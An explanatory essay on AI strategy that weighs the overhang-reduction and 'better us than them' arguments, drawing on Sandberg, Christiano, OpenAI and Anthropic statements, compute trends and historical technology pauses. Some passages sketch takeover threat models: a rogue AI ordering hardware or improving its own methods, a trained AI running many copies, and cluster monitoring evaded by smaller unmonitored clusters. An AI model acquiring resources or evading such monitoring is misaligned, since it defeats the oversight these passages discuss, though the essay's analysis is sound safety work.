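# Overhang reduction and "better us than them": two arguments for discounting the harm of speeding up AI

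## The two arguments and where they came from

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do. People who worry about AI catastrophes often ask whether such a lab makes them more or less likely. The lab's safety research counts in its favour, as does any good influence it has on laws and industry habits. Speeding up AI progress usually counts against it. Two arguments make that harm look smaller. The first, overhang reduction, is that progress made now uses up slack that would otherwise cause a sudden jump later. The second, "better us than them", is that a careful lab takes the place of less careful ones.

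The *acceleration cost* is the added risk from dangerous AI arriving earlier than it otherwise would, with less time to prepare. Researchers need years to find and test methods, and legislatures need years to pass laws. If dangerous AI arrives two years sooner, they lose two years of that work. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that rapid progress could set off races in which firms or nations deploy systems they cannot trust. It added that it might prefer a transition to powerful AI that lasted centuries.

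The word "otherwise" calls for a counterfactual comparison between the world with the lab and the world without it, rather than between the world before the lab and the world after. A new bus company may carry a thousand passengers a day, but if nine hundred of them would have taken an existing bus, it has added only a hundred riders. Likewise, if a lab releases a record-breaking model and a rival would have released its equal three months later, the lab has brought that level of performance forward by only three months. Nobody can observe the world without the lab, so the estimate depends on guesses about what rivals, investors and researchers would have done.

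An *offset* is an effect that an analyst subtracts from the harm of acceleration in such a comparison. In an invented example, a lab adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI and removes 1 through its safety research, for a net increase of 1 point. If an offset cancels 1.2 points of the harm from acceleration, 0.8 points remain, and the lab is now counted as reducing risk by 0.2 points, although it has done no extra safety research. The size of an offset matters because a large enough one can reverse the verdict on a lab.

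### Overhang, timelines and takeoff

The first argument is about *overhang*, which is unused capacity for AI progress that developers could draw on quickly once something releases it. Writers use the word for three different things.

*Compute overhang*, or hardware overhang, exists when current AI systems use less computing hardware than is available or than developers could soon buy. It is like a bakery with twenty ovens where nobody knows how to make bread. Once someone learns the recipe, all twenty ovens can start at once.

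*Algorithmic overhang* consists of easy improvements in methods that nobody has yet found or applied. Similarly, a commuter who has driven the same slow route for years could halve the journey in the same car by taking a short cut one street away.

*Capability overhang* refers to abilities that existing models have, or could be given with little extra work, but that people have not noticed or used, much as a phone may have a document scanner that its owner has never found.

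Writers use the terms "compute overhang" and "algorithmic overhang" inconsistently. *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. That is close to algorithmic overhang, and the entry lists a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI. The two are easy to confuse because a better method is often what puts idle hardware to work. But they have different remedies, since making fewer chips shrinks a compute overhang but leaves undiscovered methods still to be found.

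A *timeline* is the time left until AI reaches a stated level, here usually the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. A short or long timeline can be followed by either a slow or a fast takeoff, and the overhang argument is a claim about how the length of the timeline is linked to the speed of takeoff.

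### Overhang: from a 2010 talk to OpenAI's strategy

That link appears clearly in a conference paper by Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a popular forecast that computers would soon match the processing power of the human brain at low cost, and that human-level AI would follow within decades. Critics replied that having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

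Sandberg (2010) summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*. Since 1970, hardware had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Software seemed to depend on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working for ten. If human-level AI arrives early, it will probably need about as much hardware as its makers can afford, so there will be little spare capacity for more copies and further growth will have to wait for new machines. If the software takes decades longer while chips keep improving, the first human-level AI will need only a small part of the available hardware, and its makers can run many copies, or faster and larger versions, almost at once. Sandberg concluded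 that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that is both late and smooth. A sharp transition would leave little time to make the systems docile and would reward whoever cut corners to be first.

The overhang argument assumes that if AI arrives early, a shortage of hardware will keep growth slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) challenges this assumption. It argues that once AI automates AI research, better software could speed up the search for still better software enough to overcome diminishing returns. Growth could then be fast even if AI arrives early and every chip is already in use.

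Sandberg's post also contains an early version of advice that AI developers would later welcome. If a late, sharp transition looked likely, he suggested, people should try to remove the software obstacles to AI sooner, or speed up a different technology, the emulation of human brains on computers. He also mentioned the opposite remedy, deliberately slowing Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power), and asked who would want that. Either speeding up AI software or slowing down chips could close the gap between hardware and software, so the overhang argument alone gives no reason to prefer the first. That preference comes from a judgment about which is feasible.

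The idea spread over the next few years. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, described digital minds copied across cheap hardware until they outnumbered people, running thousands or millions of times faster than human brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, to takeoff speed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading-group guide, the chapter is about how fast a human-level system might become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the guide, reports that Bostrom found fast hardware progress broadly undesirable, largely because he thought each further year without advanced AI carried a low risk compared with the one-off risk of creating it. But he allowed that haste looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, since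 advanced technology might save some of them from dying.

In February 2023 the idea became part of a leading lab's public strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a slow takeoff. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. An early arrival of AGI seemed to him to make coordination easier, and it seemed more likely to bring a slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

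Even if AGI arrived next year, there would be some overhang as defined above, because it includes hardware that developers could soon buy, and they would still have years of chip purchases ahead of them. The remark about compute makes sense if the alternative is the late case of 2010, in which software lags while chip factories keep running. A long timeline caused by slow improvement in chips would not increase the overhang in this way. So the overhang argument favors short timelines over only some kinds of long timelines. Altman's later efforts to raise money for AI chip manufacturing also fit poorly with the argument, since more factories mean more hardware waiting for the next advance in software.

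Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI linked its preference for gradual change to its practice of releasing successively stronger models to let people and institutions adjust while the stakes were fairly low. The company said it would change its plans if the balance of pros and cons shifted, for instance if releases were accelerating an unsafe race. Scott Alexander was not reassured. In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the document to an admirable statement on climate change from ExxonMobil.

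### "Better us than them": from OpenAI to Anthropic

The other argument predates OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

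He then asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. The copy of the email in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field, put the technology in some sort of nonprofit for the world's benefit, and support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. OpenAI was incorporated that December.

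Musk's account of the pitch is similar, though he now says he was deceived. In the complaint *Elon Musk v. Samuel Altman* (2024), his lawyers allege that Altman sold him on a safer and more open venture that would serve as a "meaningful counterweight to Google's DeepMind". Because a complaint gives only one side's case, the 2015 email is better evidence of what Altman argued at the time. In it, he starts from the premise that powerful AI will come whatever he does, then claims that his group would handle it better than whoever would otherwise be in front. Every later version of the argument has the same structure. Altman gives no reason for the second claim and does not explain what Google would do wrong.

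Anthropic, whose founding team included people who had led the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, began with a different emphasis. *Core views* says the company exists mainly because safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how methods change with scale, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from work on large models. Access through another company's product would not be enough, because some of this work requires training models and looking inside them.

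None of that depends on displacing anyone else, and the company treated acceleration as a harm to avoid. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and it began offering Claude to the public once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. The reasoning behind the delay was that releasing a model others have nearly matched changes the pace of the field less than releasing one far ahead of them. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the case unpersuasive because it left out the incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and staff would face, and the effect of the company's conduct on other labs.

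The displacement argument is explicit in Anthropic's later wording. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They later describe the strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The bet is therefore a response to bad circumstances, but the passage does not settle how bad they are or whether the company's own participation makes them worse. Holden Karnofsky, who contributed to the constitution, has defended the reasoning more fully elsewhere.

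### Weak and strong forms

Each argument has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that speeding up AI does real harm, but less than it seems to. The strong form is that speeding up AI is good on balance, which requires considerably more assumptions to be true. The two forms are easy to confuse in conversation.

In the overhang argument, the *pull-forward ratio* (s) is the number of years by which dangerous AI arrives earlier for each year by which present capabilities do. If a lab brings present capabilities forward by twelve months and s is 1, dangerous AI also arrives twelve months sooner, so there is no offset. If the lab did this partly by using up slack, later progress is slower and s might be a half, in which case dangerous AI arrives six months sooner. The weak form of the argument requires only that s be below 1.

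The strong form requires something to make up for those six months, and more time with better systems to study could do so. In the example, the world loses twelve months before today's capabilities arrive and gains six months between then and the arrival of dangerous AI. The trade is worthwhile only if a month of the later period is worth more than two of the earlier. The *late-year weight* (v) is the value of a year of safety work close to dangerous AI, relative to a year of it now. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has offered numbers for this kind of trade.

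The key quantity in "better us than them" is the *displacement fraction* (d), the share of a lab's contribution to progress that rivals would have made if the lab did not exist. If d is three quarters, only a quarter of the contribution counts as acceleration, and if d is 1, none of it does. Displacement alone can reduce the harm from acceleration to zero but no further, so the strong form of the argument needs an additional premise, that having this lab in front lowers the risk by more than any remaining speed-up raises it. The *competitive response* (r), the extra speed of rivals that the lab's presence causes, increases the harm again, possibly above its level before the discount for displacement.

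Altman's 2015 email belongs with the strong form, since he wanted the new group to get there first. Sandberg tentatively makes the strong form of the overhang argument when he suggests removing software obstacles early. Anthropic's position is harder to place, because it bets that participation does good on balance but could also think that the acceleration involved does harm and that other benefits outweigh it.

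Critics mostly target the strong form. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the view that AI should advance as quickly as possible so that the smartest systems always need a large share of the world's computing power. It calls this "suicidal" because a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is too far away. That is a serious objection to racing, because a smoother approach to a system nobody can control may still end in disaster. But it does not show that a year of progress today brings dangerous AI a full year closer, and someone who opposes racing altogether can still think that s is below 1.

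## How faster progress now could mean slower progress later

The pull-forward ratio s is below 1 only if some of the progress a lab makes today would have come later anyway. Suppose that AI stands at 50 points on an invented scale, gains 10 points a year and becomes dangerous at 100, five years from now. A lab then finds 10 points of improvements all at once, bringing present capabilities forward by a year. If the field still gains 10 points a year after that, dangerous AI arrives in four years instead of five, and s is 1. But if other developers would have found half of those improvements before the danger point, later progress is 5 points lower because those gains have already been made. Dangerous AI then arrives in four and a half years, and s is a half.

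This discount does not apply if growth is steadily exponential. If a lab moves an exponential curve forward by a year, every later milestone also comes a year sooner. The overhang argument therefore depends on a stock of easy gains that shrinks as people use it. Such a stock can build up in public awareness of what models can do, in spending, in methods and in hardware, and the argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

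### Public awareness

The best-known argument about awareness is in Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends his earlier work at OpenAI. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The method makes chatbots more useful, and some safety researchers thought it had sped up the whole field by making AI more profitable.

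Christiano replied that without RLHF people would underestimate AI systems for longer. The gap between what models can do and what investors and officials believe they can do would widen until a striking product revealed it and investment rose sharply. Making models visibly useful early closes the gap while it is still small. He expected this effect, together with a similar one in spending, to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

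ChatGPT had exposed such a gap two months before Christiano wrote. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment, because it set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano answered that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT mattered because a free chat window let millions of people try a kind of model whose abilities they had not appreciated, and that the release of GPT-4 would probably have done the same. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

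If Christiano is right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, ChatGPT moved the rush forward by only about four months. In that case the harm was small, but so was the offset, because the gap would have closed within four months anyway and had little time left to grow. The offset from awareness is large only where people would otherwise have stayed unaware for years.

### Spending

In the same essay, Christiano says he thinks it is "significantly better" for the training run that produces transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a more expensive run is harder to scale up quickly. A company that succeeds with a $1 billion run can try one ten times larger for $10 billion, which several technology firms could pay in cash. After a $10 billion run, the same step costs $100 billion, and even the richest firms need time to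 raise that much and build the data centres.

Spending early thus makes it harder to increase spending later. If developers hold back, the capital available for AI builds up until a convincing demonstration prompts investors to spend it. Christiano has argued that if labs bought every available chip this year, they would get an immediate boost from training bigger models. The next boost would have to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more chips, and the one after that for new factories, so each step would take longer than the last.

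Better methods complicate this picture because they also make the decisive run cheaper. If a lab discovers how to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a $10 billion run becomes a $1 billion run. Using up the slack in methods can therefore increase the slack in spending, which moves the world towards the case that Christiano likes less.

### Methods

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy. In what he calls the compute argument, people could study an AI of IQ 200 and perhaps use it as a research assistant, but they might be unable to control a later AI of IQ 1000, so the time between the two should be as long as possible. If researchers have already found the easy improvements in methods, the first AI can become much smarter only by getting more hardware. Adding hardware is slow and hard to hide, because a company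 that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a giant computer. If researchers haven't found those improvements, the first AI could find them itself and reach IQ 1000 on the hardware it already has.

Christiano made a related point about language-model agents, programs that let a model work through a long task step by step. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a small extra investment could improve AI a great deal, and companies would make that investment as soon as agents looked profitable. He called this neglect "dry tinder". He guessed that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, but he would have hesitated to speed up agents deliberately as a way to improve safety.

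Both versions assume that researchers can find the easy improvements early, which isn't true of all of them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of a network at a time, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A researcher with only small computers would have had little reason to adopt it. Growing hardware therefore keeps adding to the stock of easy improvements, so early research can't permanently exhaust it.

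Researchers also need hardware to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, ten times as much labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Alexander's IQ 200 system would therefore still depend on hardware while it looked for better methods. This supports the compute argument, because scarce chips would slow the system down, but it also means that adding chips speeds up the discovery of methods.

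### Hardware

Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 paper describes the hardware version, in which computing power accumulates while software lags, until a software breakthrough makes that power usable.

This overhang grows only if one input keeps advancing while another stands still, so the effect of a slowdown depends on what continues during it. If everyone on Earth fell asleep tonight and woke up in twenty years, the chip factories would have stopped too, and takeoff would be as fast as it would have been without the delay.

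*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) applies this to a current proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The paper points out that companies under such a limit would still have reason to look for better training methods. Unused discoveries would accumulate until someone stole them, a company broke the agreement or the limit rose. Other ways of slowing AI also make faster progress possible later. If labs move chips away from research, they can move them back, and if they delay releases, they build up a stock of stronger, unreleased models.

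The three nevertheless favour the limit. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that a limit that lasts or rises gradually may never release the overhang all at once. They would also restrict research on training methods to keep an overhang from building up. Evidence from past delays is needed to judge whether progress catches up after a delay.

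### Where the argument fails or reverses

Some safety researchers argue that closing an overhang always does the damage they fear, because finding an unnoticed ability in an existing model is just discovering a new capability sooner. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They say that for a few years hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick, and that this slowed the whole field. Christiano disputes this history. He thinks the trick caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

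Defenders accept that closing an overhang advances capabilities now, but argue that progress could be slower afterwards. Two extreme cases show what this depends on. In the first, pressing a button completes half of the remaining research at once, then halts all research until the original schedule catches up. Dangerous AI arrives on the same date as before, people have longer to study advanced models, and s is 0. In the second, dangerous AI requires only one more trick, which nobody has noticed yet, so finding it brings dangerous AI immediately. Real cases are closer to the first when other people would soon have closed the gap anyway and the early demonstration attracts no additional money or talent. ChatGPT meets the first condition if Christiano is right about GPT-4, but it is hard to believe that it fully meets the second.

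Alexander reconstructed the compute argument but doubted it. It works only if moving faster now gives people more time later, and only if companies and governments use that time well. He also noticed that OpenAI was not behaving like a company that wanted people to adjust gradually, which would wait for society and safety researchers to absorb each model before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

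Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object on different grounds in the online companion to If Anyone Builds It. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. Minds went from chimpanzee-level to human-level gradually from one generation to the next, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. Likewise, an AI that uses much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains because a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human draws about as much as a large light bulb.

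If they are right about how much room for improvement remains, the effect behind the overhang argument is small. With today's methods thousands of times less efficient than the best possible ones, a few extra years of research would not exhaust the easy improvements, and later progress would hardly slow.

Their other objection is that training hardware becomes available for other work once training ends. Training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token (a word or part of a word) as running it. By a rough calculation, a cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days if it ran equally efficiently. That is about 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Real systems generate text less efficiently than this, but even 10,000 copies would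 be a large workforce. The 2010 argument assumed that an early human-level AI would leave its makers little hardware for extra copies, which is wrong if the AI needs far more hardware to train than to run.

When timelines are very short, speeding up AI can increase the overhang instead of reducing it, which puzzled readers of OpenAI's 2023 statement. While spending on hardware is still far from its limit, each year of waiting brings it closer to that limit, so hurrying leaves a larger overhang. Altman's claim holds where developers have already bought nearly all the hardware they can and are waiting mainly for better chips.

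### Altman's chip plans

The argument is weakest when a lab speeds up AI by paying for more chips. A chip factory takes years to build, so money invested in one today does almost nothing for present models but adds a lot to the hardware available later. Christiano reasons that s must average 1 across all the inputs to AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings dangerous AI exactly one day closer. He thinks s is probably below 1 for software and AI-specific investment, and well above 1 for the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

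In February 2024, a year after Altman's statement on overhang, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even one per cent of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Critics immediately saw a contradiction, because a scarcity of chips was meant to slow takeoff and Altman now wanted to increase the supply. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the overhang argument had been a hollow excuse for racing.

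A defender of the plan replied that gradual spending still slows takeoff. He argued that the danger comes from catch-up growth after a long lull. If investment starts early and every new chip is used for AI immediately, progress is gradual and people live for longer with systems that are powerful but not yet dangerous. Another defender, who works on AI processors, compared the two cases to launching a rocket and filling its tanks with explosives. He added that chips designed for today's models might be unable to run a very different and more dangerous kind of system, in which case they would not add to a general stock.

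Critics replied that the relevant comparison was between a world with OpenAI and the extra chips and a world with OpenAI but without them, rather than between gradual and sudden progress. If a breakthrough in methods comes, more hardware will be available to exploit it in the first world. Factories that can make specialised chips also make it easier to produce other kinds. Nor can every way of speeding up AI slow takeoff, because if a century of progress in every field happened overnight, dangerous AI would arrive the next morning. Anyone who thinks that speeding up AI smooths the transition has to name a bottleneck that the speedup leaves in place, and most people who made the argument had named chips. The plan's first defender eventually conceded that he might have been carried away, and said that if he had $7 trillion to spend, he would rather put half of it into research on controllable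 AI.

The critics have the stronger argument. An early, steady build-up may well be safer than a late, sudden one, but funding more factories does not prevent the late one, and it means more chips will exist whenever the breakthrough comes. Altman did not raise $7 trillion, though by 2025 OpenAI had signed computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

### Which overhangs are growing in 2026

Little AI hardware now stands idle, so the overhang that Christiano compared to dry tinder is mostly gone. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Demand had still overtaken supply by spring 2026, and the rent on four-year-old H100 processors,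 which had been falling, was rising steeply. Agents are the main reason, since a single instruction can keep an agent running for hours. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated the world's capacity to run models and found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than that capacity.

Room to buy more hardware is also shrinking, measured by how many more times spending can double. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This fits Christiano's account of spending, which predicts a burst followed by slower growth. Money and memory are both becoming constraints. According to a June entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash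 flow in the third quarter of 2026. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory production this year and 69 per cent next year. But it gives 2030 as the conventional estimate of when AI will use most advanced chipmaking capacity, so if dangerous AI arrives before then, it will still have room to expand.

Meanwhile, the amount of hardware that a lab could redirect towards a new kind of AI is growing quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data centre that Anthropic now uses, had the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, so it could complete a run of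 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped ten times that capacity in one family of AI chips in a single quarter of 2026. Nearly all of this hardware is already serving customers or running experiments, but its users could switch it to something more valuable within days.

The largest labs are also locking in more computing power. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic, while Anthropic has taken over Colossus 1 from Elon Musk's AI company. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel and his host discuss how the two labs are on course to control most of the world's usable computing power. If so, the firms most likely to find a better method will already have the hardware to exploit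 it.

LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters will fail if smaller, unmonitored ones can train frontier models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, but that the largest may have used more. Even so, better methods have made every existing chip more useful, including those owned by less careful developers.

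Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If researchers were using up a fixed stock of easy improvements, we would expect progress to slow, but so far it has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that a measure of their prediction error on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. The results cover one company and one dataset, and larger training runs may explain part of the change, but the results show no sign that the easy improvements are running out.

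AI may be replenishing the stock. Ajeya Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI has probably already pushed Anthropic past the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 per cent of the company's speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half after counting the extra computing power Anthropic would have given its researchers to keep up with their AI assistants. On either estimate, current progress helps produce later progress, which pushes s up towards 1 or beyond it.

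Capability overhang is harder to measure, but there are signs that it can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from later reinforcement learning. A model like GPT-4o therefore had considerable unused potential that more training could bring out. The public may also know less about the best existing systems than it did in 2023. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were working with Mythos, the company's strongest model, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. The longer a lab works with a model that others cannot try, the more the gap in public knowledge that ChatGPT once closed can reopen.

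## Whether progress catches up quickly after a delay

The overhang offset depends on how much of a delay developers would later make up. Zach Stein-Perlman described two extremes in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. In one, the level of AI that labs could build keeps rising during a pause, and labs jump to that level as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old speed from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind for good. The pull-forward ratio s is 0 if labs catch up fully and 1 if they don't catch up at all. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in the middle but did not know where.

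### Pauses in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that history contained a good analogue. A few months later, Jeffrey Heninger looked for one in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023). He wanted a technology that relies heavily on one input, as AI relies on chips, and whose progress was paused by an outside event, such as a war or a ban, while the input kept improving. If progress then caught up quickly, a graph would show a steady trend, a flat stretch, and a steep climb back to the trend.

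He searched the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and AI Impacts' 21 case studies of discontinuous progress. He looked at several hundred graphs in all. When a graph had the right shape, he tried to find out what had caused the pause and the growth after it. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised. He found no good example.

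The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into more urgent work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines had improved a great deal in the meantime. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. Progress then stalled again, just short of the trend Heninger had extrapolated from 1920–1940. He added that few people put much money into land speed records. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner, and growth would have been smoother.

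Optical cables match the expected shape better, but Heninger did not count them because the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought a bigger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as existing designs reached their limits and sped up when physicists invented new ones. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology that could have gone on improving.

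Prohibition is closer to a policy pause. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while general industrial methods improved and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He offered three possible reasons why catch-up is rare:

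- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and the Asilomar conference replaced it a year later with strict guidelines, some of which remain.
- A ban destroys enthusiasm. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. The money may return quickly when the ban ends, but the people take longer.
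- The input may stop improving too. Record-breaking cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engines improved without them. AI companies buy a large share of the world's graphics chips, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a pause.

Nuclear power is an example of a technology where people expect little catch-up after a delay. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope for costs ten times lower, but if the old trend had continued in the background, they should expect costs a million times lower. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, though he still thought a hardware overhang was plausible enough to worry about.

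One reader asked why the answer was a flat no when the land speed record had partly caught up. Another suggested a counterexample, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships while aircraft kept improving. The US Navy began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more. Heninger looked into this with a naval historian and found that the available tonnage figures could be off by more than a factor of two. The historian added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built far fewer in peacetime with or without a treaty. A third reader thought nuclear power had an overhang of unused reactor designs, but expected growth to be slow at first if the rules changed, because the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and supply chains.

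The most important objection is that AI may have an unusual bottleneck. Progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so a pause builds up nothing for developers to exploit later. If AI progress depends mainly on cheap computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper during a pause, developers can exploit the cheaper computation when they resume.

Heninger's evidence is also weaker than the several hundred graphs suggest. Most of those technologies never went through an outside pause while their main input improved, so they could not have shown catch-up. Of the two clear cases, one partly caught up and the other has no usable cost data. The study is good evidence that technologies do not always catch up fully, but it provides little evidence of how likely catch-up is when the conditions for it exist.

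### Do the inputs keep improving?

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that progress would catch up quickly after a pause. Belrose expected governments to restrict AI software but leave hardware research alone, because graphics chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could put the whole gain into training. Ending it gradually would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause, and Belrose doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

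*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the sixteenfold gain from ten years of cheaper hardware equals about two years of normal growth. The jump might be alarming, but as far as hardware is concerned, AI would still be about eight years behind where it would have been without the delay. Critics and defenders of pauses often argue about different questions here, because a pause can be followed by a dangerously fast year and still produce a long delay.

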